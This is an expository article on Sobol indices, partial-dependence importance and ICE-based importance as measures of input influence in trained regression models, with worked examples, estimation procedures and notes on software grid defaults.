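# Sobol indices, SHAP importance and partial-dependence importance as measures of input influence in regression models

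## Trained regression models, their inputs and the variance of their predictions

Sobol indices, SHAP importance and partial-dependence importance measure how much each input matters to a trained regression model. Each measure gives every input one number, which analysts use to rank the inputs. The ranking might show which features of a house most affect a price estimate, or which dimensions of a wing most affect a drag estimate. The three measures can rank the same model's inputs differently, even in exact arithmetic on a model with three inputs, because each summarises a different aspect of the function.

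A regression model is a function f that takes values for d inputs, x1 to xd, and returns one number, f(x1, …, xd). *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) fits such a model to house sales in the city of Ames. Its inputs include the quality of the materials, the neighbourhood and the living area, and its output is the logarithm of the sale price. During training, an algorithm picks f from a large family of candidate functions so that its predictions come close to known outcomes. After that, f stays fixed. Anyone who can give it inputs and see its predictions can study it, even when its formula is too complicated to follow, as with a sum of hundreds of decision trees.

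Such a study describes only f. Whether changing an input would change the real outcome, rather than the prediction, is a causal question, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position Paper* that this cannot be determined from the predictive model alone.

An input's influence depends on both the formula of f and the input distribution, which is the probability distribution over input values against which one measures influence. Greenwell and colleagues use the example f = 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of an evenly spread input is its range squared, divided by 12, so the term 3·x1 has variance 9/12 = 0.75 and the term −5·x2 has variance 25/12, about 2.08. By this measure, x2 is more influential. If x1 instead ranges from 0 to 2 and f stays the same, the variance of 3·x1 rises to 3 and x1 becomes more influential.

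An engineer exploring designs usually chooses the input distribution by setting a range for each design variable and letting the variables vary independently. The joint distribution is then the product of the individual input distributions, so the value of one input gives no information about the others. A data analyst usually takes the distribution from the data, where inputs can be correlated. In housing data, for example, large houses also tend to have more bathrooms. The definitions below assume independent inputs.

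With f and an input distribution in hand, the prediction f(X) at a randomly drawn input X is itself a random number. Its mean is the average prediction, and its variance, the prediction variance, is the average squared distance from that mean:

Var(f) = E( (f(X) − E f(X))² )

Here E is the average over the input distribution. In the linear example, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the prediction variance is 0.75 + 2.08, or about 2.83. This variance measures the spread of the model's predictions, not their error. A model with large errors can have a small prediction variance, and a model that always predicts the same number has zero prediction variance.

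Many of the models to which people apply these measures are surrogate models. A surrogate model is a fast model fitted to the results of a slow simulation, such as one of the air flow around a wing. As *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) explains, engineers can run the simulation only a limited number of times, so they run it at selected input settings and train a regression model on the results. They can then query the regression model as often as they like. Common choices are polynomials, Gaussian processes (which interpolate smoothly between the known runs) and neural networks. In machine learning, "surrogate" often means a simple, readable stand-in for a complicated model, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) notes, but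 here it always means the emulator of a simulation.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that most surrogates rely on evenly spread sample points and assume independent inputs. The independent case is therefore often the right one for them. However, a ranking computed on a surrogate holds for the simulation only as far as the surrogate is accurate.

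An explanation of a regression model can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behavior across its whole input region. An engineer investigating a failure needs a local explanation of why the model predicts a high load for a particular turbine setting, while an engineer deciding which variables to work on first needs a global one. The two can differ sharply. For example, if f = x² and x ranges from −1 to 1, the slope at x = 0 is zero, so a local analysis by slopes finds no influence there, yet x accounts for all the variation in the predictions. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) makes the same distinction, treating a derivative at one point as local sensitivity and global sensitivity as a property of the model over its whole input region. Sobol indices and partial-dependence importance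 are global measures. SHAP explains single predictions, and analysts average its values to get a global measure.

### Where the three measures come from

Sobol indices, the oldest of the three measures, come from the study of simulation models. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, a paper in Russian that appeared in English in 1993, proved that a function splits into summands of different dimensions and proposed a way to estimate, by random sampling, how sensitive the function is to any group of inputs. In 2001 he called the indices themselves "more or less evident" and considered the sampling algorithm the breakthrough. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced a method for building a model out of many small decision trees and suggested plotting the average prediction against one input to show what such a model had learned.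 Greenwell and colleagues (2018) turned this partial-dependence plot into an importance score by measuring how far the curve is from flat, since a flat curve suggests that the input matters little. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs.

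Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the inputs of a simulation affect its output. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning "evolved largely independent" of this field, and their best evidence is that the two fields developed some of the same methods. Researchers in sensitivity analysis had long used a decomposition of functions that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Machine learning researchers now use it under a different name, and many of them are unaware of the older work. In Scholbeck and colleagues' account, Friedman's partial dependence redeveloped part of this decomposition. Both fields also began using Shapley values within a few years of each other.

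The two fields are separate partly for a practical reason. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) observe in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that machine-learning models are quick to run but can have hundreds or thousands of inputs, while models in physics and engineering can be very slow to run and have comparatively few. A method that suits one kind of model may be useless for the other, so Herren and colleagues doubt that the mathematical link between the fields has obvious immediate consequences in practice. The link is nevertheless what we need to compare the three measures, because with independent inputs all three summarize Hoeffding's decomposition.

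### The functional ANOVA decomposition

ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance". The functional ANOVA decomposition writes a trained model as a constant, plus a function of each single input, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the inputs together:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x1, …, xd)

There is one component for every subset of the inputs, so three inputs give 8 components and ten give 1,024. Any f can be written as such a sum, for example by setting the last component to f and all the others to zero. To rule out this trivial choice, every component except the constant must average to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others.

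For independent inputs this condition leaves no freedom. Average f over all its inputs, and every component except the constant vanishes, so f_0 is the average prediction. Next, hold x1 at some value and average over the rest. Every component that involves another input vanishes, and what survives is f_0 + f_1(x1). This gives

f_1(x1) = E(f | x1) − f_0

where E(f | x1) is the average prediction with x1 held fixed. The component f_1 is the main effect of x1: how far the average prediction moves from its overall level when x1 takes a given value. Holding two inputs fixed gives the pair component in the same way:

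f_12(x1, x2) = E(f | x1, x2) − f_1(x1) − f_2(x2) − f_0

A component like this, which depends jointly on two or more inputs, is an interaction. The component for a larger set of inputs is the prediction averaged over the other inputs, with those in the set held fixed, minus the components of all the set's smaller subsets.

In a chemical example from Sobol′, x1 and x2 are the amounts of two elements. If each has a small main effect but their interaction is large, this suggests that the elements affect the output mostly through compounds containing both.

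The zero-average condition also makes the components uncorrelated, a property that Sobol indices depend on directly. Any two different components other than the constant have different sets of inputs, so at least one input, x_k, appears in only one of them. If we multiply the two components and average the product over x_k with all other inputs fixed, the component without x_k is a constant factor, and the other averages to zero because x_k is one of its own inputs. The product therefore averages to zero at every setting of the remaining inputs, and so overall. Since both components have mean zero, their covariance is also zero.

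This argument uses independence when it holds the other inputs fixed. If x_k were correlated with them, its distribution would change with their values, and the average needed for the covariance would no longer be the one that the definition sets to zero. The decomposition can be extended to correlated inputs, but Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that only part of this orthogonality then holds.

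The variances now add up. Subtract f_0 from f, square the sum of the remaining components, and average. The squared terms give the variance of each component, and the cross terms are covariances, all zero:

Var(f) = Σ Var(f_i) + Σ Var(f_ij) + … + Var(f_12…d)

The linear example was the simplest case of this. It has two main effects, with variances 0.75 and 2.08, and no interactions.

With ten inputs this sum has 1,023 terms, one for every component except the constant. That is too many for a useful summary, but in practice a few terms usually dominate. Sobol′ credits the chemist Herschel Rabitz with suggesting that low-order components account for most of the output in many mathematical models. Ferrere and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that main effects and pair interactions often captured most of the prediction variance.

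### A model with one main effect and one interaction

Consider a model with three inputs,

f = a·x1 + x2·x3

where a is a fixed number and each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. Every input has mean 0, and its square is always 1. The average prediction is therefore a·0 + 0·0 = 0, so f_0 = 0.

The main effect of x1 is the average prediction over x2 and x3 with x1 held fixed. The product x2·x3 averages to zero, so f_1 = a·x1. The main effect of x2 is zero at both of its values, because a·x1 averages to zero and so does x2·x3, since x3 is as often −1 as +1. By symmetry, the main effect of x3 is also zero. Fixing x2 and x3 leaves x2·x3, and neither input has a main effect to subtract, so f_23 = x2·x3. The other two pairs have no interaction, because fixing x1 and either of the other inputs leaves only a·x1, which is already the main effect of x1. The three-way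 interaction is zero because these terms account for the whole prediction.

| Component | Function | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| f_1 | a·x1 | a² |
| f_2 | 0 | 0 |
| f_3 | 0 | 0 |
| f_12 | 0 | 0 |
| f_13 | 0 | 0 |
| f_23 | x2·x3 | 1 |
| f_123 | 0 | 0 |

The model has four possible predictions, a + 1, a − 1, −a + 1 and −a − 1, each with probability 1/4. Their mean is 0 and their mean square is a² + 1, so the total variance is a² + 1, as expected.

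The components match the terms of the formula because the inputs are fair and two-valued. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for such inputs, the functional ANOVA decomposition is the expansion of f into products of distinct inputs, each with its own coefficient. Multiplying f by a product and averaging the result gives that product's coefficient, which is 1 for x2·x3 and 0 for x2 alone.

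Averaged over the other inputs, the prediction is 0 whether x2 is −1 or +1. In any single case, however, changing x2 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 2 when x3 is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x3 is −1, and these changes cancel in the average. Whether x2 counts as an important input therefore depends on how one attributes the variance of 1 that x2 and x3 produce only through their interaction.

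The cancellation also depends on the inputs being fair. Suppose x2 and x3 stay independent, but each is +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so each has mean 1/2. Averaging x2·x3 over x3 with x2 fixed now gives x2/2. The mean of x2·x3 is 1/4, so the main effect of x2 is x2/2 − 1/4, with variance 3/16. The main effect of x3 has the same variance. The interaction becomes (x2 − 1/2)·(x3 − 1/2), with variance 9/16. The three variances sum to 15/16, the variance of x2·x3 under the new distribution. The model's formula has not changed, but the variance of the interaction has fallen by 7/16. Of that, 6/16 has moved to the main effects, which were zero with fair inputs, and the other 1/16 is the fall in the variance of x2·x3 from 1 to 15/16.

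## Sobol indices as shares of prediction variance

The Sobol index of a component is its variance divided by Var(f), which is its share of the prediction variance. For independent inputs, the indices of all the components sum to 1. Since there is one index for every component, analysts usually report just two numbers per input: the index of its main effect, and that index plus the indices of every interaction that includes the input.

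### The first-order index

The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var( E(f | X_i) ) / Var(f)

The numerator is the variance, across values of X_i, of the average prediction, where each average is taken over the other inputs with X_i held fixed. The documentation for *sobol_indices*, a function in the Python library SciPy, illustrates this with a plot of the predictions against X_i, cut into vertical slices, with the mean height of the points marked in each slice. If the means are all equal, S_i is zero.

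The average prediction at a given X_i is f_0 + f_i(X_i), and the constant f_0 adds no variance. The numerator is therefore the variance of the main effect:

S_i = Var(f_i) / Var(f)

The index also has a meaning in terms of knowledge. For any input, the prediction variance splits into two parts:

Var(f) = Var( E(f | X_i) ) + E( Var(f | X_i) )

The second part is the average variance that remains once X_i is known, so the first part is the expected reduction in variance from learning X_i. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) describes S_i as the average fractional reduction in variance from fixing X_i.

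The reduction holds only on average, and a particular value of X_i can raise the variance. A standard test case, the Ishigami function, shows how:

f = sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

Each input is spread evenly between −π and π, and the prediction variance is 13.84. Fixing x3 at 0 lowers the variance to 6.6. Fixing it at π raises the variance to 63.8, because x3 then multiplies sin x1 by almost 11. Averaged over all values of x3, the variance is still 13.84, so S_3 = 0.

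### The total index and the second-order index

The total index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996, reverses the roles of X_i and the other inputs:

T_i = E( Var(f | all inputs but X_i) ) / Var(f)

The total Sobol index T_i is the share of the prediction's variance expected to remain once every input except X_i is known. It equals the variance of the prediction when only X_i varies, averaged over the settings of the other inputs and divided by the total variance.

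With the other inputs fixed, any component that does not involve X_i is a constant and adds no variance. The components that do involve X_i still vary, and each averages to zero over X_i. The variance at that setting is therefore the average square of their sum. Averaging over the other inputs removes the cross terms, because the components are uncorrelated, and leaves the variances of all the components that involve X_i. For three inputs,

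T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123

Here S_12 is the second-order index of x1 and x2, the share of variance that comes from their interaction. For any pair,

S_ij = Var(f_ij) / Var(f) = Var( E(f | X_i, X_j) ) / Var(f) − S_i − S_j

It can be computed from the right-hand side by subtracting the shares that each input explains alone from the share that the two explain together. Sobol′ notes that sampling error can make such differences inaccurate, but that the largest indices, which are the ones of interest, are affected least.

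The Ishigami function has a single interaction, between x1 and x3, with S_13 = 0.244. Since S_3 is zero, T_3 is also 0.244. The interaction makes T_1 (0.558) larger than S_1 (0.314). The input x2 interacts with nothing, so S_2 and T_2 are both 0.442. SciPy's documentation attributes the share of x3 to "correlations" between x3 and x1, but the correct term is "interaction", since the inputs are independent.

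### Why the two sets of indices have different sums

The first-order indices leave out every interaction, so they sum to at most 1. The total indices count each interaction once for every input in it (twice for a pair, three times for a triple), so they sum to at least 1. If the model has no interactions, both sums equal 1 and S_i = T_i for every input.

The sum of the total indices, called the mean dimension of the model, is the average number of inputs in a component, with each component weighted by its share of the variance. For the Ishigami function it is 1.244.

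Sobol′ computes the indices for a product of eight factors, one for each input. Two factors range from 0 to 2 and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two strong inputs and 0.021 for each of the six weak ones, and they sum to 0.78. The corresponding total indices are 0.497 and 0.041, and they sum to 1.24. Both sets of indices rank the same two inputs highest in this example, but Sobol′ warns that ranking by first-order indices is insufficient when their sum is much less than 1.

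Because total indices count interactions more than once, they can't be added as shares of the variance. Two inputs with total indices of 0.5 and 0.4 may together account for anything from 0.5 to 0.9 of the variance. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, consider this a loss of interpretability, though it affects only sums of total indices, not the meaning of each one. The Shapley effect avoids the problem by splitting the variance of each interaction equally among its inputs, and for independent inputs it always lies between S_i and T_i, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) note in *Variable importance without impossible data*.

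### The running example at a = 0.6

In the running example, f = a·x1 + x2·x3 with a = 0.6, the main effect of x1 has variance 0.36 and the interaction between x2 and x3 has variance 1, so the prediction variance is 1.36.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.735 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.735 |
| Sum | 0.265 | 1.735 |

The definitions give the same numbers directly. Once x2 is known, there are still four equally likely predictions, 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.6. Their variance is 1.36, the same as before x2 was known, so S_2 = 0. If x1 and x3 are known but x2 is not, there are two possible predictions that lie 2 apart, with variance 1, so T_2 = 1/1.36 = 0.735. The sum of the total indices exceeds 1 by S_23 = 0.735 because T_2 and T_3 both include that interaction.

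x1 is the only input that matters by first-order index, but it has the smallest total index.

The linear model from the previous section, 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2 with inputs between 0 and 1, has the same shares, 0.265 for x1 and 0.735 for x2. In the linear model, however, S_2 and T_2 are both 0.735 because x2 does not interact with x1. An input with a total index of 0.735 can therefore act independently or only in combination with another input, and only the first-order index distinguishes the two cases.

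The indices also depend on the input distribution. If x2 and x3 are +1 with probability 3/4, as in the variant above, S_2 rises from 0 to 0.145 and T_2 falls from 0.735 to 0.578.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

A trained model usually has no formula simple enough for such arithmetic, so analysts estimate both indices from the model's predictions at random inputs. The usual procedure has six steps.

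1. Draw two tables of input values, A and B, each with N rows and d columns. Draw every entry independently from the distribution of its own input, so that each row is one complete setting of the inputs.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the copy A_i. A row of A_i differs from the matching row of A only in the value of X_i, and shares only the value of X_i with the matching row of B.
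3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the d copies. This takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. Estimate Var(f) from the predictions on A and B.
5. For T_i, take the difference between the predictions on each row of A and the matching row of A_i, square it, average over the rows, halve the result and divide by Var(f).
6. For S_i, subtract the prediction on each row of A from the prediction on the matching row of A_i, and multiply the difference by the prediction on the matching row of B. Average over the rows and divide by Var(f).

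Step 5 is Jansen's formula:

T_i ≈ (1/2N) · Σ ( f(A) − f(A_i) )² / Var(f)

The formula works because the expected squared difference between two independent draws from any distribution is twice its variance. Matching rows of A and A_i contain independent draws of X_i and share the values of all other inputs. Half the squared difference between their predictions therefore estimates the variance due to X_i at that setting, and the average over rows estimates the numerator of T_i. Jansen published the formula in 1999, but Saltelli and colleagues trace it to a 1982 Russian-language paper by Šaltenis.

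Step 6 uses products of predictions instead of differences. The product of the predictions at two points averages f_0² + Var(E(f | X_i)) if the points share only X_i, and f_0² if they share no inputs. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the numerator of S_i.

In the running example, suppose a row of A is (1, −1, 1), with prediction −0.4, and the same row of B is (−1, 1, −1). Replacing A's value of x2 with B's gives (1, 1, 1), with prediction 1.6. The prediction changes by 2, and half the square of that is 2. In about half of all rows, A and B have the same value of x2, so the change is zero. Half the squared change therefore averages 1 across rows, and dividing by the prediction variance of 1.36 gives T_2 = 0.735. For x1 the change is either 1.2 or zero, so the average is 0.72/2 = 0.36 and T_1 = 0.265.

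With ten inputs and N = 1,000, the procedure takes 12,000 runs. An analyst who wants only the total indices can skip the runs on B, which leaves N(d + 1) runs. Adding all the second-order indices raises the number to N(2d + 2), according to the documentation of UQpy, another Python library.

Estimating only the first-order indices can take much less computation. Saltelli and colleagues explain that one can sort a single sample by X_i, fit a smooth curve to the predictions and take the variance of that curve. The same sample works for every input, so the number of predictions needed does not grow with d. This method does not work for T_i, which would require sorting by all the other inputs at once.

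#### How accurate the estimates are

SciPy's documentation recommends at least 4,096 rows for a problem with three inputs, which means 20,480 model runs. Its Ishigami example uses 1,024 rows, and all six estimates are within 0.005 of the exact values. More complicated models need more rows. Sampling error can make an estimated first-order index slightly negative, even though the true index cannot be. Using more rows reduces this error. Quasi-random sequences, which cover the input region more evenly than random points, usually reduce it too.

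Several formulas for T_i have the same average, but their errors on a finite sample differ greatly. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) tested eight of them on thousands of randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and compared the estimated ranking of the inputs with the true one. The median correlation was about 0.9 for Jansen's formula and three others, about 0.35 for three more, and about 0.2 for the last. Some of the weaker formulas reversed the true ranking in some runs.

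The "true" indices in that test came from Jansen's formula on a larger sample, which might have slightly favoured that formula. Sobol′ proved, without relying on such a test, that the squared-difference formula for the total index never has a larger variance than the product formula. For first-order indices, he found that the product formula does at least as well as the squared-difference formula. The procedure above therefore uses squared differences for total indices and products for first-order indices.

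Adding tables to the design gives more squared differences per model run. For ten inputs, one row of the two-table design for total indices gives 10 squared differences from 11 runs, and a three-table design gives 30 from 21. But the extra differences reuse the same input values, so for a fixed number of runs the sample covers the input region less well. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that two tables outperform designs with more.

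### Indices from surrogate models

Twelve thousand runs take little time on a typical trained model, but would take more than a year on a simulation that needs an hour per run. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of runs, and use surrogates instead. Sobol indices can be computed from some surrogates without sampling.

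One such surrogate is the polynomial chaos expansion, a polynomial whose terms are chosen to suit the input distribution. Apart from the constant, the terms have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the prediction variance is the sum of these terms' squared coefficients. S_i is the share of this sum from terms in x_i alone, and T_i is the share from all terms containing x_i. The running example already has this form, with coefficients 0.6 and 1, whose squares are the 0.36 and 1 from before.

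Most of the computation goes into the simulation runs needed to fit the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 3 in ten inputs has 286 coefficients, and Le Gratiet and colleagues' rule of thumb is two to three runs for each, or roughly 570 to 860. The number rises steeply with more inputs or a higher degree, but in most problems the majority of coefficients are negligible, and specialised algorithms fit only the ones that matter.

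For a Gaussian process surrogate, *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (Marrel, Iooss and colleagues, 2008) shows that, with independent inputs and a common type of correlation function, the first-order index reduces to integrals over one or two variables that are quick to compute. A Gaussian process also estimates its own error between the known runs. Marrel and colleagues use this estimate to compute a confidence interval for the index, which is particularly useful when there are few simulation runs and the surrogate is poor.

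Francom and Nachtsheim measured how much a surrogate reduces the number of runs needed to estimate Sobol indices for a ten-input model of material strength. Their surrogate, built from pieces of simple curves and fitted to 1,000 runs, gave the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of the model. Direct sampling with 1,000 runs gave unreliable or highly uncertain estimates, and it became more accurate than the surrogate only after tens of thousands of runs.

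### What a share of variance leaves out

Dividing by Var(f) removes the units, so doubling every prediction of a house-price model would leave each index unchanged. An input with an index of 0.7 may move prices by a few hundred dollars or by a few hundred thousand, and readers need the prediction variance as well as the indices to tell which.

Squaring removes the direction of an effect, so x2 has an index of 0.735 in the linear model whether its coefficient is −5 or +5. The index also does not show the effect's shape, since a straight line, a step and a U-shaped curve can all have the same variance. In Francom and Nachtsheim's strength model, one input explains about 70% of the variance by itself, but only a plot of its main effect shows that the predicted stress falls along a curve as this input increases.

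Squaring also increases the relative differences between inputs. The coefficients 3 and 5 in the linear model differ by a factor of 1.7, but the indices 0.265 and 0.735 differ by a factor of 2.8.

Sobol indices measure spread only by variance, which can be the same for inputs that affect the prediction very differently. Suppose one input moves the prediction up or down by 1 with equal chance, which contributes a variance of 1. Another raises it by 10 in one case out of a hundred and otherwise does nothing, which contributes 0.99. The two inputs have almost equal indices, although an engineer worried about rare overloads would care far more about the second. Other measures compare the entire distribution of the output before and after fixing an input. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes one such group, the δ-importance measures.

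## Partial-dependence importance as movement of the average prediction

Partial-dependence importance is computed from the partial-dependence function of input i, which is the average prediction when input i has a given value v and the other inputs vary as in the data. This curve shows the shape of the input's effect, which Sobol indices do not. The importance is also in the units of the prediction, whereas Sobol indices have no units.

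PD_i(v) = E( f(v, X_rest) )

X_rest is all the inputs except i, and the average is over their joint distribution. For a house-price model, the partial dependence at a living area of 150 square metres is the average price the model would predict if every house in the data had that area and kept its other features.

The procedure for estimating the curve has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of values for the input.
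2. Copy the data and write the first grid value into every row of that input's column.
3. Run the model on all rows of the copy and average the predictions. This average is the height of the curve at that grid value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other grid value.

Greenwell and colleagues use the input's distinct values in the data as the grid, or only their deciles when there are many. With 1,000 rows, 50 grid values and ten inputs, the procedure takes 500,000 predictions, compared with 12,000 for both sets of Sobol indices with the same number of rows. Most trained models are fast enough for this. When inputs are correlated, however, some of the modified rows may describe houses that could not exist.

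Without the averaging in step 3, each row has its own curve, which shows how the prediction for that row changes with the input. Goldstein and colleagues introduced these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in 2015. The partial-dependence function is the average of the ICE curves.

### From a flat curve to a score

In Greenwell and colleagues' model of house prices in Ames, the curves for material quality, neighbourhood and living area cover a wide range of predicted prices, while those for pool quality and the number of kitchens are nearly flat. Greenwell and colleagues take a flat curve as a sign of an unimportant input, so their score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights over the k grid values v_1 to v_k:

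I_i = √( Σ ( PD_i(v_j) − mean height )² / (k − 1) )

For a categorical input such as the neighbourhood, they instead take the highest point of the curve minus the lowest and divide by four.

On the Ames model, this score and the importance measure built into the tree-fitting algorithm gave the same top three inputs, but with neighbourhood and living area in opposite order. For a model of the noise from an airfoil in a wind tunnel, the scores ranged from 5.5 decibels for sound frequency to 0.5 decibels for angle of attack. An engineer can compare these numbers directly with the noise reduction a design needs.

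### Why the score ranks inputs as the first-order index does

If the inputs are independent, fixing X_i at v does not change the distribution of the others. The partial-dependence function is then the average prediction given X_i = v, which is the constant plus the main effect:

PD_i(v) = E(f | X_i = v) = f_0 + f_i(v)

The constant adds no variance. If the standard deviation also gives each value of the input the weight that it has in the data, then

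I_i² = Var(f_i) = S_i · Var(f)

Var(f) is the same for every input, so the partial-dependence scores and the first-order Sobol indices always rank the inputs identically. The square of the score equals the first-order effect before normalisation, although Palar and colleagues describe the score itself that way. The airfoil scores of 5.5 and 0.5 decibels differ by a factor of about 11, so the corresponding first-order indices would differ by a factor of about 126.

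The identity can also save computation. An analyst who already has S_i and the prediction variance can get the score by multiplying them and taking the square root, without any grid. The curve is still worth plotting for its shape.

### How the grid and the categorical rule break the identity

The identity requires weighting grid values by their frequency in the data, which common software does not do by default. The R package pdp spaces up to 51 values evenly over the range of the input. In Python, scikit-learn's `partial_dependence` function spaces 100 values evenly between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Both grids give rare values as much weight as common ones. This matters little if the input is evenly spread, as design variables often are, but it can change the importance ranking if the input is skewed.

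Suppose that the prediction rises by 1 for every unit of an input that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most values are small and a few are large. The input's standard deviation is 1, so the score should be 1. In a sample of 1,000 rows, the largest value is typically about 7.5, and the standard deviation over pdp's default grid is about 2.2. Over scikit-learn's grid, which leaves out the long tail, it is about 0.86. A second, evenly spread input with a true score of 1.5 would have a higher first-order index than the first input but would rank below it on pdp's grid.

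A grid of quantiles or of values sampled from the data avoids most of the problem. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) recommends such grids for skewed inputs in its method, which also works on ICE curves. The pdp package offers quantiles as an option.

Greenwell and colleagues' grid of distinct values has the same fault when values repeat. The previous section ended with two inputs whose indices are almost equal. One moves the prediction up or down by 1, and the other raises it by 10 in one case out of a hundred. Each input takes only two values, so its grid has two points, and the scores are 1.4 for the first input and 7.1 for the second. The categorical rule gives 0.5 and 2.5. Both rules score the second input five times as high as the first.

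The categorical rule also underestimates the score of an input with two equally common categories. It uses a quarter of the range to estimate the standard deviation, which is fair for a bell-shaped sample of about 30 values, but the standard deviation for two equally common categories is half the range. In the running example, the true score of x1 is 0.6, but the categorical rule gives 0.3 and the formula for numerical inputs gives 0.85 on the grid of two distinct values. An analyst who treats some two-valued inputs as numbers and others as categories will therefore get scores that are not comparable.

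*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* calls the rule a practical heuristic and justifies it by arguing that a variance is not directly meaningful for categories, which have no natural order. But the variance is taken over the average predictions, which are numeric even for a categorical input. A standard deviation that weights each category by its frequency works for any input and restores the identity. The manual of the R package vip, *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2026), still gives the plain standard deviation and the quarter range as defaults, though users can replace both.

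### Opposite effects cancel in the average

The score measures only the main effect, so it misses interactions, as the first-order index does. In the running example, f = 0.6·x1 + x2·x3, the partial-dependence function of x1 is 0.6·x1, so its score is 0.6. The average prediction is 0 at both values of x2, so the score of x2 is 0, and the same holds for x3.

The ICE curves of x2 have slope +1 in rows where x3 is +1 and slope −1 in the others, so they cancel in the average if the two kinds of row are equally common. In a real sample they rarely are, and the slope of the average curve is the sample mean of x3. With 100 rows this is typically about 0.1 in size, so the estimated score is about 0.1 when it should be 0.

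Herbinger and colleagues prove the general form of this result. An ICE curve shifted to average zero equals the main effect of the input plus every interaction that involves it, evaluated at that row's values of the other inputs. ICE curves are therefore parallel unless the input interacts with others. If the inputs are independent, averaging the shifted curves over the rows removes the interactions and leaves the main effect.

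An average curve can mislead even when it isn't flat. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict survival on the Titanic, and its average curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. This curve describes neither men in the middle and lower classes, whose predicted chance of survival drops steeply over those first 20 years, nor women in the upper and middle classes, whose chance stays high at every age.

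### Greenwell and colleagues' interaction score

Greenwell and colleagues propose a second score, for pairs of inputs. It starts from the joint partial-dependence function of two inputs, x_i and x_j, which is the average prediction with both held fixed. For each value of x_j, they compute the standard deviation of this function as x_i varies, which gives the importance of x_i at that value of x_j. The standard deviation of these importances measures how much the effect of x_i depends on x_j. They then swap the two inputs and average the two results.

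The simulated test data had ten inputs. Only five affected the output, and only x1 and x2 interacted, through the term 10·sin(π·x1·x2). The score ranked that pair first for both a neural network and a boosted-tree model. On the same boosted trees, an older measure, Friedman's H-statistic, ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs highest. The test suits the new score well because the size of x1's effect changes with x2, from almost none when x2 is near 0 to large when x2 is near 1.

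In the running example, x3 changes only the direction of x2's effect. The joint function of x2 and x3 is x2·x3, and its standard deviation over x2 is 1 whether x3 is +1 or −1. The importance of x2 is therefore the same at both values of x3. The importance of x3 is also the same at both values of x2, so the interaction score is 0. The model's largest component thus scores 0 on both of Greenwell and colleagues' measures.

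The interaction score also depends on main effects. Adding 0.5·x2 to the model leaves the interaction unchanged, but the slopes in x2 become 1.5 and −0.5. Because the sizes of the slopes now differ, the interaction score rises from 0 to 0.25. In simulations, Herbinger and colleagues also found that shrinking the main effect of one input lowered the score for its interaction.

Subtracting the two single curves from the joint function before measuring the spread of the result fixes this problem. With independent inputs, the result is the interaction component plus a constant, and its variance is S_23 · Var(f), which is 1 in the running example. The second-order Sobol index thus measures the interaction that the interaction score was meant to capture.

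### Averaging the spread of the ICE curves

A different repair keeps one number per input but changes the order of the operations. Instead of averaging the ICE curves and then measuring the spread of the average, one measures the spread of each curve and then averages the results:

ICE-based importance of input i = E( SD_i( f(X_i, X_rest) ) )

SD_i is the standard deviation when only X_i varies, and the outer average is over the settings of the other inputs. Opposite slopes no longer cancel, because a standard deviation is never negative. Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) described this version in *Variable Importance Plots*, an earlier introduction to vip, and thought it "probably safest to always use ICE curves". In December 2025, Palar and colleagues treated the score formally and included a second number, the standard deviation of the curves' spreads. The ICE-based score needs no extra predictions,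 because the partial-dependence procedure already computes every ICE curve.

In the running example, every ICE curve of x2 runs between two points that lie 2 apart, so its standard deviation is 1.

| Input | Partial-dependence importance | ICE-based importance | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.265 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.735 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.735 |

The ICE-based score reverses the ranking and agrees with the total index that x2 and x3 matter most.

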